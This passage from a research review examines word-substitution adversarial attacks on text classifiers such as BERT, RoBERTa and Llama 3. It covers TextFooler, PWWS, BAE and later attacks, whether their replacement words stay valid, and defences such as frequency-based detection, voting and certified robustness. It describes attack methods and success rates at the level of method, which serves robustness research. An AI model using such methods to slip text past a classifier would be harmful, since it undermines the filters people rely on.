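Strict filtering probably rejects many valid replacements, since Hauser and colleagues' workers approved some that score below TFAdjusted's thresholds. Herel and colleagues' human corrections give an idea of how many. After they discounted the texts that readers rejected, TextFooler's success rate was still 41.5% on film-review sentences, about four times TFAdjusted's 10.6%. On Yelp the two rates are much closer, at 7.2% and 5.3%.

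The comparison is loose because Herel and colleagues attacked RoBERTa and used a lenient standard, which could account for part of the gap on film-review sentences. However, their correction may understate how often a valid attack exists. TextFooler stops at the first word where any candidate changes the prediction, so it can end on an invalid text when further searching would have found a valid one.

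The milder settings in the grid, such as 0.7 for words and 0.90 for sentences, might keep more of the valid replacements. At those settings, TextFooler still succeeds on 12% of AG-News items and 25% of Yelp reviews. But the share of valid texts among these successes is unknown, because Hauser and colleagues collected their human ratings from attacks run with the usual filters.

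## Why do invalid words fool classifiers, and what does that do to defences?

Invalid replacements often fool a classifier because they are rare in its training texts or more typical of another category. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original words and their replacements occur in the texts they used to train BERT. The table gives the median counts.

| Attack | AG-News, original words | AG-News, replacements | Yelp, original words | Yelp, replacements |
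|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |

Unlike the other attacks, BERT-Attack mostly uses fairly common words as replacements. Hauser and colleagues suggest that its loose filters let through enough common words that mislead the classifier. The other attacks are limited to words more similar to the original, so they rely on ones unfamiliar to the classifier. PWWS has no similarity filter, but WordNet limits its choice in much the same way.

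Hauser and colleagues also identified the category in which each word makes up the largest share of all words. On AG-News, this was the correct category for 53% to 67% of the original words and 9% to 25% of the replacements. On Yelp, it was the correct category for about 75% of the original words and 34% to 45% of the replacements.

AG-News has four categories and Yelp has two, so words unrelated to the category would point to the correct one about 25% and 50% of the time, respectively. TextFooler's replacements come close, at 25% and 45%, so they mostly remove evidence for the correct category. PWWS's replacements, at 16% and 34%, more often point to a different category. Some of the drop is inevitable because the attacks start by replacing the words that most support the correct prediction.

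### How an unfamiliar word changes a prediction

A simple classifier that ignores word order shows why these shifts matter. It scores a review by adding up

log (frequency of the word in positive reviews / frequency in negative reviews)

for each word, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. Suppose that "fascinating" is six times as frequent in positive reviews, "slow" is twice as frequent in negative ones, and the other words are neutral. "A fascinating but slow film" then scores log 6 − log 2 ≈ 1.10, which is positive. If an attack replaces "fascinating" with a word that never occurs in the training texts, that word contributes nothing and the score drops to −0.69. A replacement that is three times as frequent in negative reviews lowers it to −1.79.

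The classifier receives only the altered text, so it cannot compare the replacement with the original word. If the replacement is not a synonym, the new prediction doesn't show how well the classifier handles synonyms. For example, "Matches" is one of the counter-fitted neighbours of "Sets". If a classifier was trained on news that mostly uses "matches" in sports items, it is reasonable for its prediction for "Second Private Team Matches Launch Date" to move towards sport. A wrong prediction does reveal a weakness when the replacement is a rare but valid synonym.

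Hauser and colleagues remark that nobody would be surprised if such swaps fooled a classifier that ignores word order. BERT is more capable. Its pretraining also covered billions of words, so it may already have learned words that are rare in AG-News. The counts alone therefore don't prove that rarity causes the errors.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compares two attacks on RoBERTa, PWWS and the Genetic Attack, with swapping randomly chosen words for random WordNet synonyms. On IMDB reviews, the original words were typically about 12 times as frequent as their replacements for PWWS, 16 times for the Genetic Attack and 67 times for the random swaps. The replacements are therefore rare mainly because of the candidate sets they come from, and the attacks do not have to select for rarity.

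The random swaps lowered accuracy only from about 93% to 87%, whereas PWWS lowered it to 41%. Rare words are evidently not enough to fool RoBERTa unless they replace words the prediction depends on.

### Detecting attacks by word frequency

Mozes and colleagues use the difference in frequency to detect attacked texts. Their method, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), works as follows:

1. Find the words in the text whose training frequency is below a threshold.
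2. For each one, collect its WordNet synonyms and its six to eight nearest neighbours in GloVe.
3. Replace the word with the most frequent of these, if that is more frequent than the word itself.
4. Flag the text as attacked if the probability of the predicted category falls by more than a second threshold.

PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive to negative. FGWS put "smart" and "sweet" back, which restored the positive prediction at 99.9%.

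On IMDB, FGWS detected 76% of PWWS's successful attacks and 82% of the Genetic Attack's, while wrongly flagging 9% of unaltered reviews. On the single sentences of SST-2, it detected 66% and 57% respectively, and wrongly flagged 11% of unaltered sentences. These false alarm rates would be a problem in ordinary use, where few texts are attacks. If one IMDB review in 100 were a successful PWWS attack, only about 8% of the flagged reviews would be attacks.

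FGWS also raised accuracy on IMDB texts altered by PWWS from 41% to 75%. This suggests that rare words contribute to the errors, but FGWS often restores the original meaning along with a common word, as it did with "smart", so the result doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. When Mozes and colleagues restricted the attacks to replacements as frequent as the original words, the attacks became much weaker, but the restriction also left fewer candidates.

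FGWS would probably do worse against BERT-Attack, whose replacements are much more common words. Mozes and colleagues did not test attacks that take candidates from BERT. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that FGWS loses accuracy when attacks don't depend on rare words, and proposes looking for words that are out of place in their context.

RTD-Guard uses part of ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise words that another model has replaced. It hides the words that ELECTRA scores as most likely to be replacements, and flags the text as attacked if the victim model's confidence shifts by a large amount. The method needs only two queries to the victim model and no examples of attacks. Zhu and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier detectors on several word-level attacks.

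This comes closest of the recent defences to checking validity, since many invalid words fit their context badly. But a detector without access to the original text can't tell whether a fluent replacement has changed the meaning, as when "hardly memorable" becomes "just memorable".

### Training on random neighbours and voting

If attacks succeed by using unfamiliar words, training on such words should make a classifier more resistant. Hauser and colleagues tested this with a two-step defence.

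The first step changes the training. For each batch of texts, it finds the 40% of words that matter most to the prediction, leaving out stop words. It replaces each with a random word whose counter-fitted similarity to the original is above a threshold, usually 0.5, and trains on the altered texts alongside the originals. The attacks tend to use words of low similarity, so the random choice favours these by giving each candidate a weight of 1 minus its similarity. If the only candidates had similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, their chances of being chosen would be 11%, 33% and 56%.

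The second step applies when the classifier is in use. It makes eight copies of the incoming text, replaces a random 40% of the words in each with similar words, and chooses the category with the highest total classifier score across the copies. The table shows how each step affects accuracy on unaltered texts and the success rates of three attacks.

| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack |
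|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| AG-News | Training only | 94.8% | 52.4% | 10.7% | 18.6% |
| AG-News | Voting only | 87.9% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| AG-News | Both | 93.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Yelp | None | 97.3% | 90.5% | 33.3% | 49.5% |
| Yelp | Training only | 97.1% | 29.8% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Yelp | Voting only | 94.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Yelp | Both | 96.6% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

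Together, the two steps bring every attack success rate below 5% and lower accuracy by about 0.7 points on each dataset. Voting without the special training reduces accuracy far more, especially on AG-News, because an ordinary classifier makes more mistakes when 40% of the words change.

For these tests, PWWS and BERT-Attack were modified to use only replacements with a word similarity of at least 0.5, which is why their success rates start so low. The defence used the same vectors and threshold as the attacks. An attack with other candidates, such as BERT-Attack without the added filter, might do better against it.

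A more important gap is that Hauser and colleagues never attacked the whole system. They attacked the classifier without the voting step, then applied voting to the finished texts. The changed predictions in such texts are often easy to reverse, because an attack stops as soon as the prediction changes. In seven of the nine successful TextFooler attacks that Morris and colleagues print, BERT gave the wrong category a probability below 66%. A small random change could easily undo such a narrow result.

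An attacker who could query the classifier and the voting step together would keep searching until the vote was wrong. Hauser and colleagues expect this to be difficult because random copies make it harder to find the words that matter, but they did not test this.

They also concede that a text with 40% of its words randomly replaced may not be a valid input, but argue that the attacks have the same freedom. Training on such texts may teach the classifier to keep its prediction even when a swap changes the meaning. The small loss of accuracy on ordinary texts doesn't rule this out, since few of those texts differ from one another by a single decisive word.

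### Training on the attacks' own texts

Adversarial training adds successfully attacked texts to the training data, labelled with their original categories. If an invalid replacement has changed a text's category, that label is wrong. Morris and colleagues compared texts from TextFooler with texts from TFAdjusted, a stricter version of it, to see whether better replacements make better training data.

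Researchers added 7,382 film-review sentences altered by TextFooler to one copy of the original data and 825 altered by TFAdjusted to another, then trained BERT five times on each version. TextFooler's sentences lowered accuracy on the test set, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Both effects were small, and the TextFooler set was about nine times larger, so the quality of the sentences may not be the only reason for the difference.

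Neither set significantly changed how well BERT resisted the attacks. Alzantot and colleagues had found the same for the Genetic Attack, but Jin and colleagues had reported that adversarial training helped. Resistance varied considerably between training runs, so Morris and colleagues suspect that Jin and colleagues trained a single model on each dataset and happened to see an improvement.

Other results are just as uneven. Hauser and colleagues trained on 103,026 TextFooler texts for AG-News and 179,335 for Yelp, while Formento and colleagues used film-review sentences. The table shows TextFooler's success rate with and without the added texts.

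| Study | Victim model | Dataset | Ordinary training | With TextFooler's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | BERT | AG-News | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| Hauser and colleagues | BERT | Yelp | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Formento and colleagues | BERT | Film reviews | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Formento and colleagues | RoBERTa | Film reviews | 86.6% | 76.2% |

Hauser and colleagues found that training a classifier on random neighbours worked about as well as training it on TextFooler's texts for AG-News, and much better for Yelp. They suggest that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that the resulting texts are weak training data. Using random neighbours also took far less computation. Preparing the classifier for AG-News took five and a half hours, compared with 45 for collecting and training on TextFooler's texts. The benefit therefore does not depend on finding words that fool the classifier.

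Formento and colleagues had more success by changing the training objective. Their method, SemRoDe, adds a penalty when BERT's internal vectors for attacked texts differ, on average, from those for the originals. It cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT to about 55%, and also helped against attacks that draw replacement words from other sources. But the attacks used a loose sentence filter, so SemRoDe probably brings together the vectors of some texts that differ in meaning.

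### Guarantees over a fixed candidate set

Even if one attack fails, another may succeed, so Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained classifiers for which they could prove that no combination of allowed swaps changes the prediction. They allowed each word to be replaced by up to eight counter-fitted neighbours, excluding those that a language model scored as too unlikely in the original sentence. Half of the IMDB reviews have at least 10³¹ versions under these rules, far too many to test one by one.

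The proof works with ranges of values. Suppose the vectors of a word and its allowed replacements have first entries of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The first entry then lies between 0.2 and 0.9 whichever word the attacker picks. For each layer of the network, the proof computes the ranges of the outputs from the ranges of the inputs. For example, if *a* lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.4, then 2*a* − *b* lies between 0 and 1.7. If every value in the final range favours the correct category, no allowed combination of replacements can change the prediction. Training pushes the worst value in the final range towards the correct answer.

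The best classifier was provably correct on every allowed version of 74.2% of IMDB reviews. Its accuracy under the Genetic Attack was 75.0%, so the proven figure was close to the true one. An ordinary classifier of the same kind was only 7.9% accurate under attack. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. These networks were small. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too wide to be useful for BERT.

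Such a guarantee covers only the words in the candidate set. Suppose the set for "Sets" in the space headline contains "Determines" and "Matches" but not "Announces". The proof would then rule out errors caused by "Determines", which is useful, but would not cover "Announces", the better replacement. It would also guarantee the same prediction with "Matches", even if the headline no longer belonged in the same category. A text can also fail certification because of one invalid word, even if the classifier is right on every valid version.

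Jia and colleagues relied on Alzantot and colleagues' finding that such swaps preserve a text's category. Workers in a later study by Morris and colleagues rated the Genetic Attack's texts poorly for preserving meaning. However, Jia and colleagues also prevent repeated swaps of the same word, because these can make the meaning drift.

Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, those words to their own neighbours, and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in one group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that kept its prediction for every swap along the chain would have to treat "good" and "bad" alike. So no classifier can satisfy the guarantee for every possible text and still tell praise from criticism. They call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient for understanding language.

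The choice of candidate set can also make a defence lose more accuracy on unaltered texts. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises an earlier method, SAFER, for connecting many unrelated words, and reports that SAFER's accuracy on unaltered texts had to fall from 96% to 82% for it to gain some robustness.

Recent work recognises part of the problem. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) criticises most guarantees for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's candidate set. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) makes the same criticism and limits how sharply a classifier's output can change, but it still defines a word's synonyms as its *k* nearest neighbours. *CluCERT* (2025), which extends guarantees to large language models, takes candidates mainly from WordNet and adds vector neighbours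 and specialist word lists. WordNet should supply more real synonyms, though PWWS shows that many will have the wrong sense.

### When odd text still needs the right category

One could reply that a deployed classifier has to handle whatever people submit, valid or not. A spammer does not care about grammar if the message still reaches readers and sells the product. Hauser and colleagues name spam filters and fake-news detection as uses for their defence, and Morris and colleagues accept that some settings call for looser filters.

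The reply is convincing when an invalid replacement leaves the text's category unchanged, as readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study found for most of TextFooler's texts. It is much less convincing for BAE's texts, which those readers often put in the other category.

Accuracy on attacked texts, the usual measure of a defence, does not distinguish these cases because it always counts the original category as correct. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* reports gains on this measure for defences that hide words and refill them with a masked language model, or that remove noise from a text's internal vectors. A defence that restored the original category for every BAE text would get a perfect score but disagree with readers on nearly half of them.

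A spammer also has no reason to replace words only with their neighbours in counter-fitted vectors. Spammers can misspell words, insert new ones and rewrite sentences, so a test of a spam filter on odd text should include these changes.

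## Which other sources of candidates yield more valid replacements?

Systems built for lexical substitution have the strongest evidence that they can find valid replacements, but researchers have mostly tested them on ordinary sentences, not in attacks. WordNet synonyms that match the word's sense in the sentence and suggestions from large language models look promising but have less evidence. People asked to fool a classifier are not a reliable source of valid replacements. Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 still use the old sources.

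### WordNet synonyms for the right sense

An attack could first identify a word's sense in its sentence, as Chiang and Lee's program does, and then take only the synonyms WordNet lists for that sense. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", this leaves just "commend". PWWS doesn't identify the sense first, so most of its replacements have the wrong sense.

There seems to be no human test of an attack restricted in this way, but the ratings of PWWS give a rough idea of what to expect. Hauser and colleagues' workers rated 13% of its replacements above "somewhat agree" in context, and Chiang and Lee counted 16% to 20% as matched-sense synonyms. These figures suggest that the workers would have approved at most about 64% to 80% of the matched-sense synonyms, and fewer if they also approved some replacements with the wrong sense. The 13% comes from only 100 pairs, though, so the true limit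 could be much higher.

The restriction would also exclude many good words. Only 9.4% of the replacements that people gave Kremer and colleagues were WordNet synonyms of the original word in any sense. "Federal" in "Federal Mogul" would rightly have no candidates, but "sets" in the space headline would lose "announces" as a candidate. The attack would still have to put each synonym in the right grammatical form, and if it misidentified the sense, it could again offer "urge" as a replacement for "recommend".

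### Lexical substitution systems

The top candidate from Zhou and colleagues' system matched a human annotator's substitute 51.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for BERT's plain predictions of a hidden word, the method BAE uses.

The 51.1% probably understates how many of the top candidates are valid, because a good word counts as a miss if no annotator thought of it. If an attack used only the top candidate for each word, and each had an independent 51.1% chance of being valid, two replacements would both be valid 26% of the time and three would all be valid 13% of the time. The same calculation with Hauser and colleagues' ratings of TextFooler gives much lower figures, 6% and 1.4%, although the standards differ, since one study counts matches with annotators and the other uses ratings.

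But such an attack would rarely succeed. When Formento and colleagues gave TextFooler one candidate per word instead of 50, its success rate fell from 84% to 12%. A longer list would make the attack succeed more often but would include words that the system ranks lower, and the benchmark doesn't show how many of those lower-ranked words are valid.

### Replacements written by people

People understand what a sentence means and can choose from their whole vocabulary, so they might write better attacks than algorithms do. Mozes and colleagues tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021). They trained 43 Mechanical Turk workers to attack a RoBERTa classifier by replacing words in IMDB reviews. The workers saw the words that mattered most to the prediction highlighted. The researchers collected 170 altered reviews and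 ran four automatic attacks on the same texts, including SememePSO, which chooses replacements by comparing units of meaning called sememes.

The workers' texts were about as natural as the automatic attacks' texts but preserved the sentiment of the reviews less well. The workers also fooled the classifier less often, but this difference disappeared once the researchers counted only texts that kept their sentiment and were grammatical and natural. The workers' clear advantage was that they needed an average of 10.9 queries per text, compared with about 140,000 for SememePSO.

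The goal of the task probably explains the poor result for sentiment. Kremer and colleagues asked people only to preserve the meaning, and nearly all the replacements they checked were good. Mozes and colleagues' workers also had to change a classifier's prediction, which is easy to do by weakening the praise or criticism, for example by replacing "wonderful" with "decent". Preserving sentiment is also a looser requirement than preserving meaning, since a review can stay positive while its details change.

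A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), examined the words themselves. It kept only the texts whose sentiment other workers considered unchanged. The table converts the paper's average differences in log frequency to ratios, and its cosine distances to similarities. Frequencies come from the classifier's training texts.

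| Attack | Original word's frequency compared with the replacement's | Average word similarity | Sentiment words among originals | Sentiment words among replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.8 times | 0.53 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Genetic Attack | 4.5 times | 0.56 | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| TextFooler | 12 times | 0.43 | 19.8% | 14.2% |
| SememePSO | 11 times | 0.34 | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| BAE | 7.4 times | 0.31 | 16.5% | 4.3% |

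People used rare words much less often than the automatic attacks did, and their replacements were closer to the originals than those of any attack except the Genetic Attack. BAE often removed sentiment altogether, since few of its replacements appear in the sentiment lexicon the researchers used.

The similarities are useful for comparing attacks but not for judging filters. TextFooler's released program rejects any word with a similarity below 0.5, so its average could not be 0.43 if Mozes and colleagues had used the same vectors. They state that they used counter-fitted GloVe vectors, whereas the attacks' vectors come from Paragram, which probably explains the mismatch. They also had to leave out pairs containing a word without a vector, including 42% of BAE's pairs and 24% of the workers'.

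Even when people chose the replacements, the words in successful attacks were less similar to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.48 compared with 0.56 in failed attacks. A better source of candidates therefore doesn't remove the incentive to choose words further from the original meaning. The evidence covers only film reviews, and the researchers had no information on how well the workers knew English.

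### Large language models

A user can give a large language model the whole sentence, point out a word and ask for replacements that keep the meaning. BERT is not trained to find such replacements. People and GPT-4 both rated the attack in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* well above older attacks.

Those attacks can differ in their search and filters as well as their candidates, so the ratings don't show what share of a language model's suggestions are valid. A better test would use the language model, BERT and the counter-fitted vectors to suggest replacements for the same words, and have people judge every candidate in context. It should include words with no valid replacement, such as "Federal" in "Federal Mogul", and let the language model return no candidates for them.

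### Results for Chinese

The same problems appear outside English. Liu, Cai and Qi (2023), in *Expanding Scope*, adapted synonym substitution attacks to Chinese and compared four sources of candidates:

- **HowNet**, a database that describes each word by its sememes. The attack takes the five words with the most similar descriptions.
- **Masked prediction** with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that can predict words of several characters.
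- **Homophones**, which are characters with the same pronunciation.
- **Look-alikes**, which are characters that share part of their written form.

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program first divides the text into words. The attack never changes stop words or replaces the same word twice, and it requires a sentence similarity above 0.9, as measured by multilingual USE. The victim models were a BERT classifier of shopping reviews and a RoBERTa classifier of news. The paper calls the second task entailment, but its labels are news topics.

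Four volunteers rated 30 altered texts per attack from 1 to 5 on "consistency" (how well the original category still fits) and "fluency" (how well the sentence reads).

| Texts | Candidates | Attack success | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | HowNet | 56.5% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| Reviews | Masked prediction | 48.0% | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Reviews | Homophones | 49.6% | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Reviews | Look-alikes | 31.0% | 3.75 | 3.31 |
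| News | HowNet | 75.0% | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| News | Masked prediction | 75.8% | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| News | Homophones | 86.2% | 4.43 | 3.57 |
| News | Look-alikes | 59.8% | 3.90 | 3.73 |

HowNet has the lowest scores on both measures for both kinds of text, even though the attack takes only five candidates per word. Limiting the number of candidates is evidently not enough to ensure valid replacements if the source doesn't account for the sentence. Liu, Cai and Qi found many words that did not suit their context. In a report about an anime director, for example, a term for the lead player in a musical ensemble replaced "director". They suggest that the classifiers withstand common synonyms, so attacks succeed mainly with distant ones.

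Masked prediction again produced fluent texts with a different meaning. In a hotel review, it replaced the word for "there is no" before "Wi-Fi" with the word for "use", although the paper's English translation still reads "There is no WiFi". In a news item, it changed the "China Open" to a "China show". The classifier then labeled the item entertainment instead of sports, and a reader who saw only the altered text might well do so too.

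Homophones received the highest consistency scores, but they are not synonyms. One attack changed "not good" to characters that mean "department good" but sound almost the same. Chinese readers often see such typing errors and can recover the intended word. The high scores reflect this ability, so they don't help identify valid synonyms.

The sentence filter was also unreliable. It lowered the success rate of the HowNet attack on reviews from 81.2% to 56.5% but made almost no difference on news. With four volunteers and 30 texts per attack, small differences between the ratings are weak evidence, and the volunteers did not rate whether the texts kept their exact meaning.

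### Candidate sources in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks often introduce a new search method but keep an old source of candidates. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) aims to find important words with fewer queries. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of words that together keep a prediction from changing. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) both develop attacks on one model and then use them against another. The first targets text classifiers, and the second targets models that match images with captions.

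| Attack | Candidates | Filters and limits | Evaluation of the altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belde and colleagues | WordNet synonyms, most similar first | No limit on the number of words replaced in the main tests | Sentence similarity and share of text changed |
| PivotAttack | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | Limit on the share of words replaced; keeps the candidate closest to the original text | USE similarity and LanguageTool errors; people judged word importance, not meaning |
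| HQA-VLAttack | Counter-fitted vectors; BERT-Attack's method for words without a vector | Word similarity above 0.4; one word per caption | No human ratings |
| SEP-Attack | A "synonym set" for each word | Only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs; at most 15% of the text changed | Attack success is the stated measure |

Liang and colleagues choose counter-fitted vectors because they "better preserve synonymy and antonymy". This is true of antonymy, but Chiang and Lee found that, on average, only about 1.2 of a word's 30 neighbours are WordNet synonyms, and most of those fit the wrong sense of the word.

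The automatic scores for PivotAttack don't show whether its replacements are valid. Its altered Yelp reviews have an average USE similarity of 99.5%, but they average about 133 words and the attack changes only 1% of the words. In the simplified encoder that adds up word vectors, replacing one of 133 words with an unrelated one would still give a similarity of 132/133, or 99.2%. All six attacks in the comparison score between 99.3% and 99.5%.

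*HQA-VLAttack* argues for counter-fitted vectors because a masked language model may fill the gap in "I ___ you" with either "love" or "hate". This is a fair criticism of masked prediction, but the paper also claims that counter-fitted vectors guarantee consistent meaning. Its minimum similarity is only 0.4, while TextFooler's program uses 0.5, and readers still rejected most of TextFooler's replacements. The attack then picks the altered caption that a model scores as least similar to the image. This favours words that make the caption wrong, and the victim model may then be right not to match it to the image.

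Belde and colleagues try WordNet synonyms in turn and don't describe restricting them to the right sense, so their attack probably shares PWWS's main fault. They measure similarity with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, citing its strong correlation with human judgements, but Chiang and Lee had tested the same encoder and found it unsuitable for detecting invalid replacements. These problems matter less for the paper's main purpose of comparing search methods, since the comparison can be fair if all the methods use the same candidates. But the paper's success rates, such as 98% against Llama 3 on IMDB, don't show how often the model fails on valid text.

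*SEP-Attack* reports a success rate of 99.1% against BERT on IMDB. The attack replaces words until about 20% of the text has changed, then restores some of the original words until the change is no more than 15%. IMDB reviews average about 215 words, so an altered review of that length could contain about 32 replacements. Even if each replacement had a 90% chance of being valid, independently of the others, all 32 would be valid only about 3% of the time.
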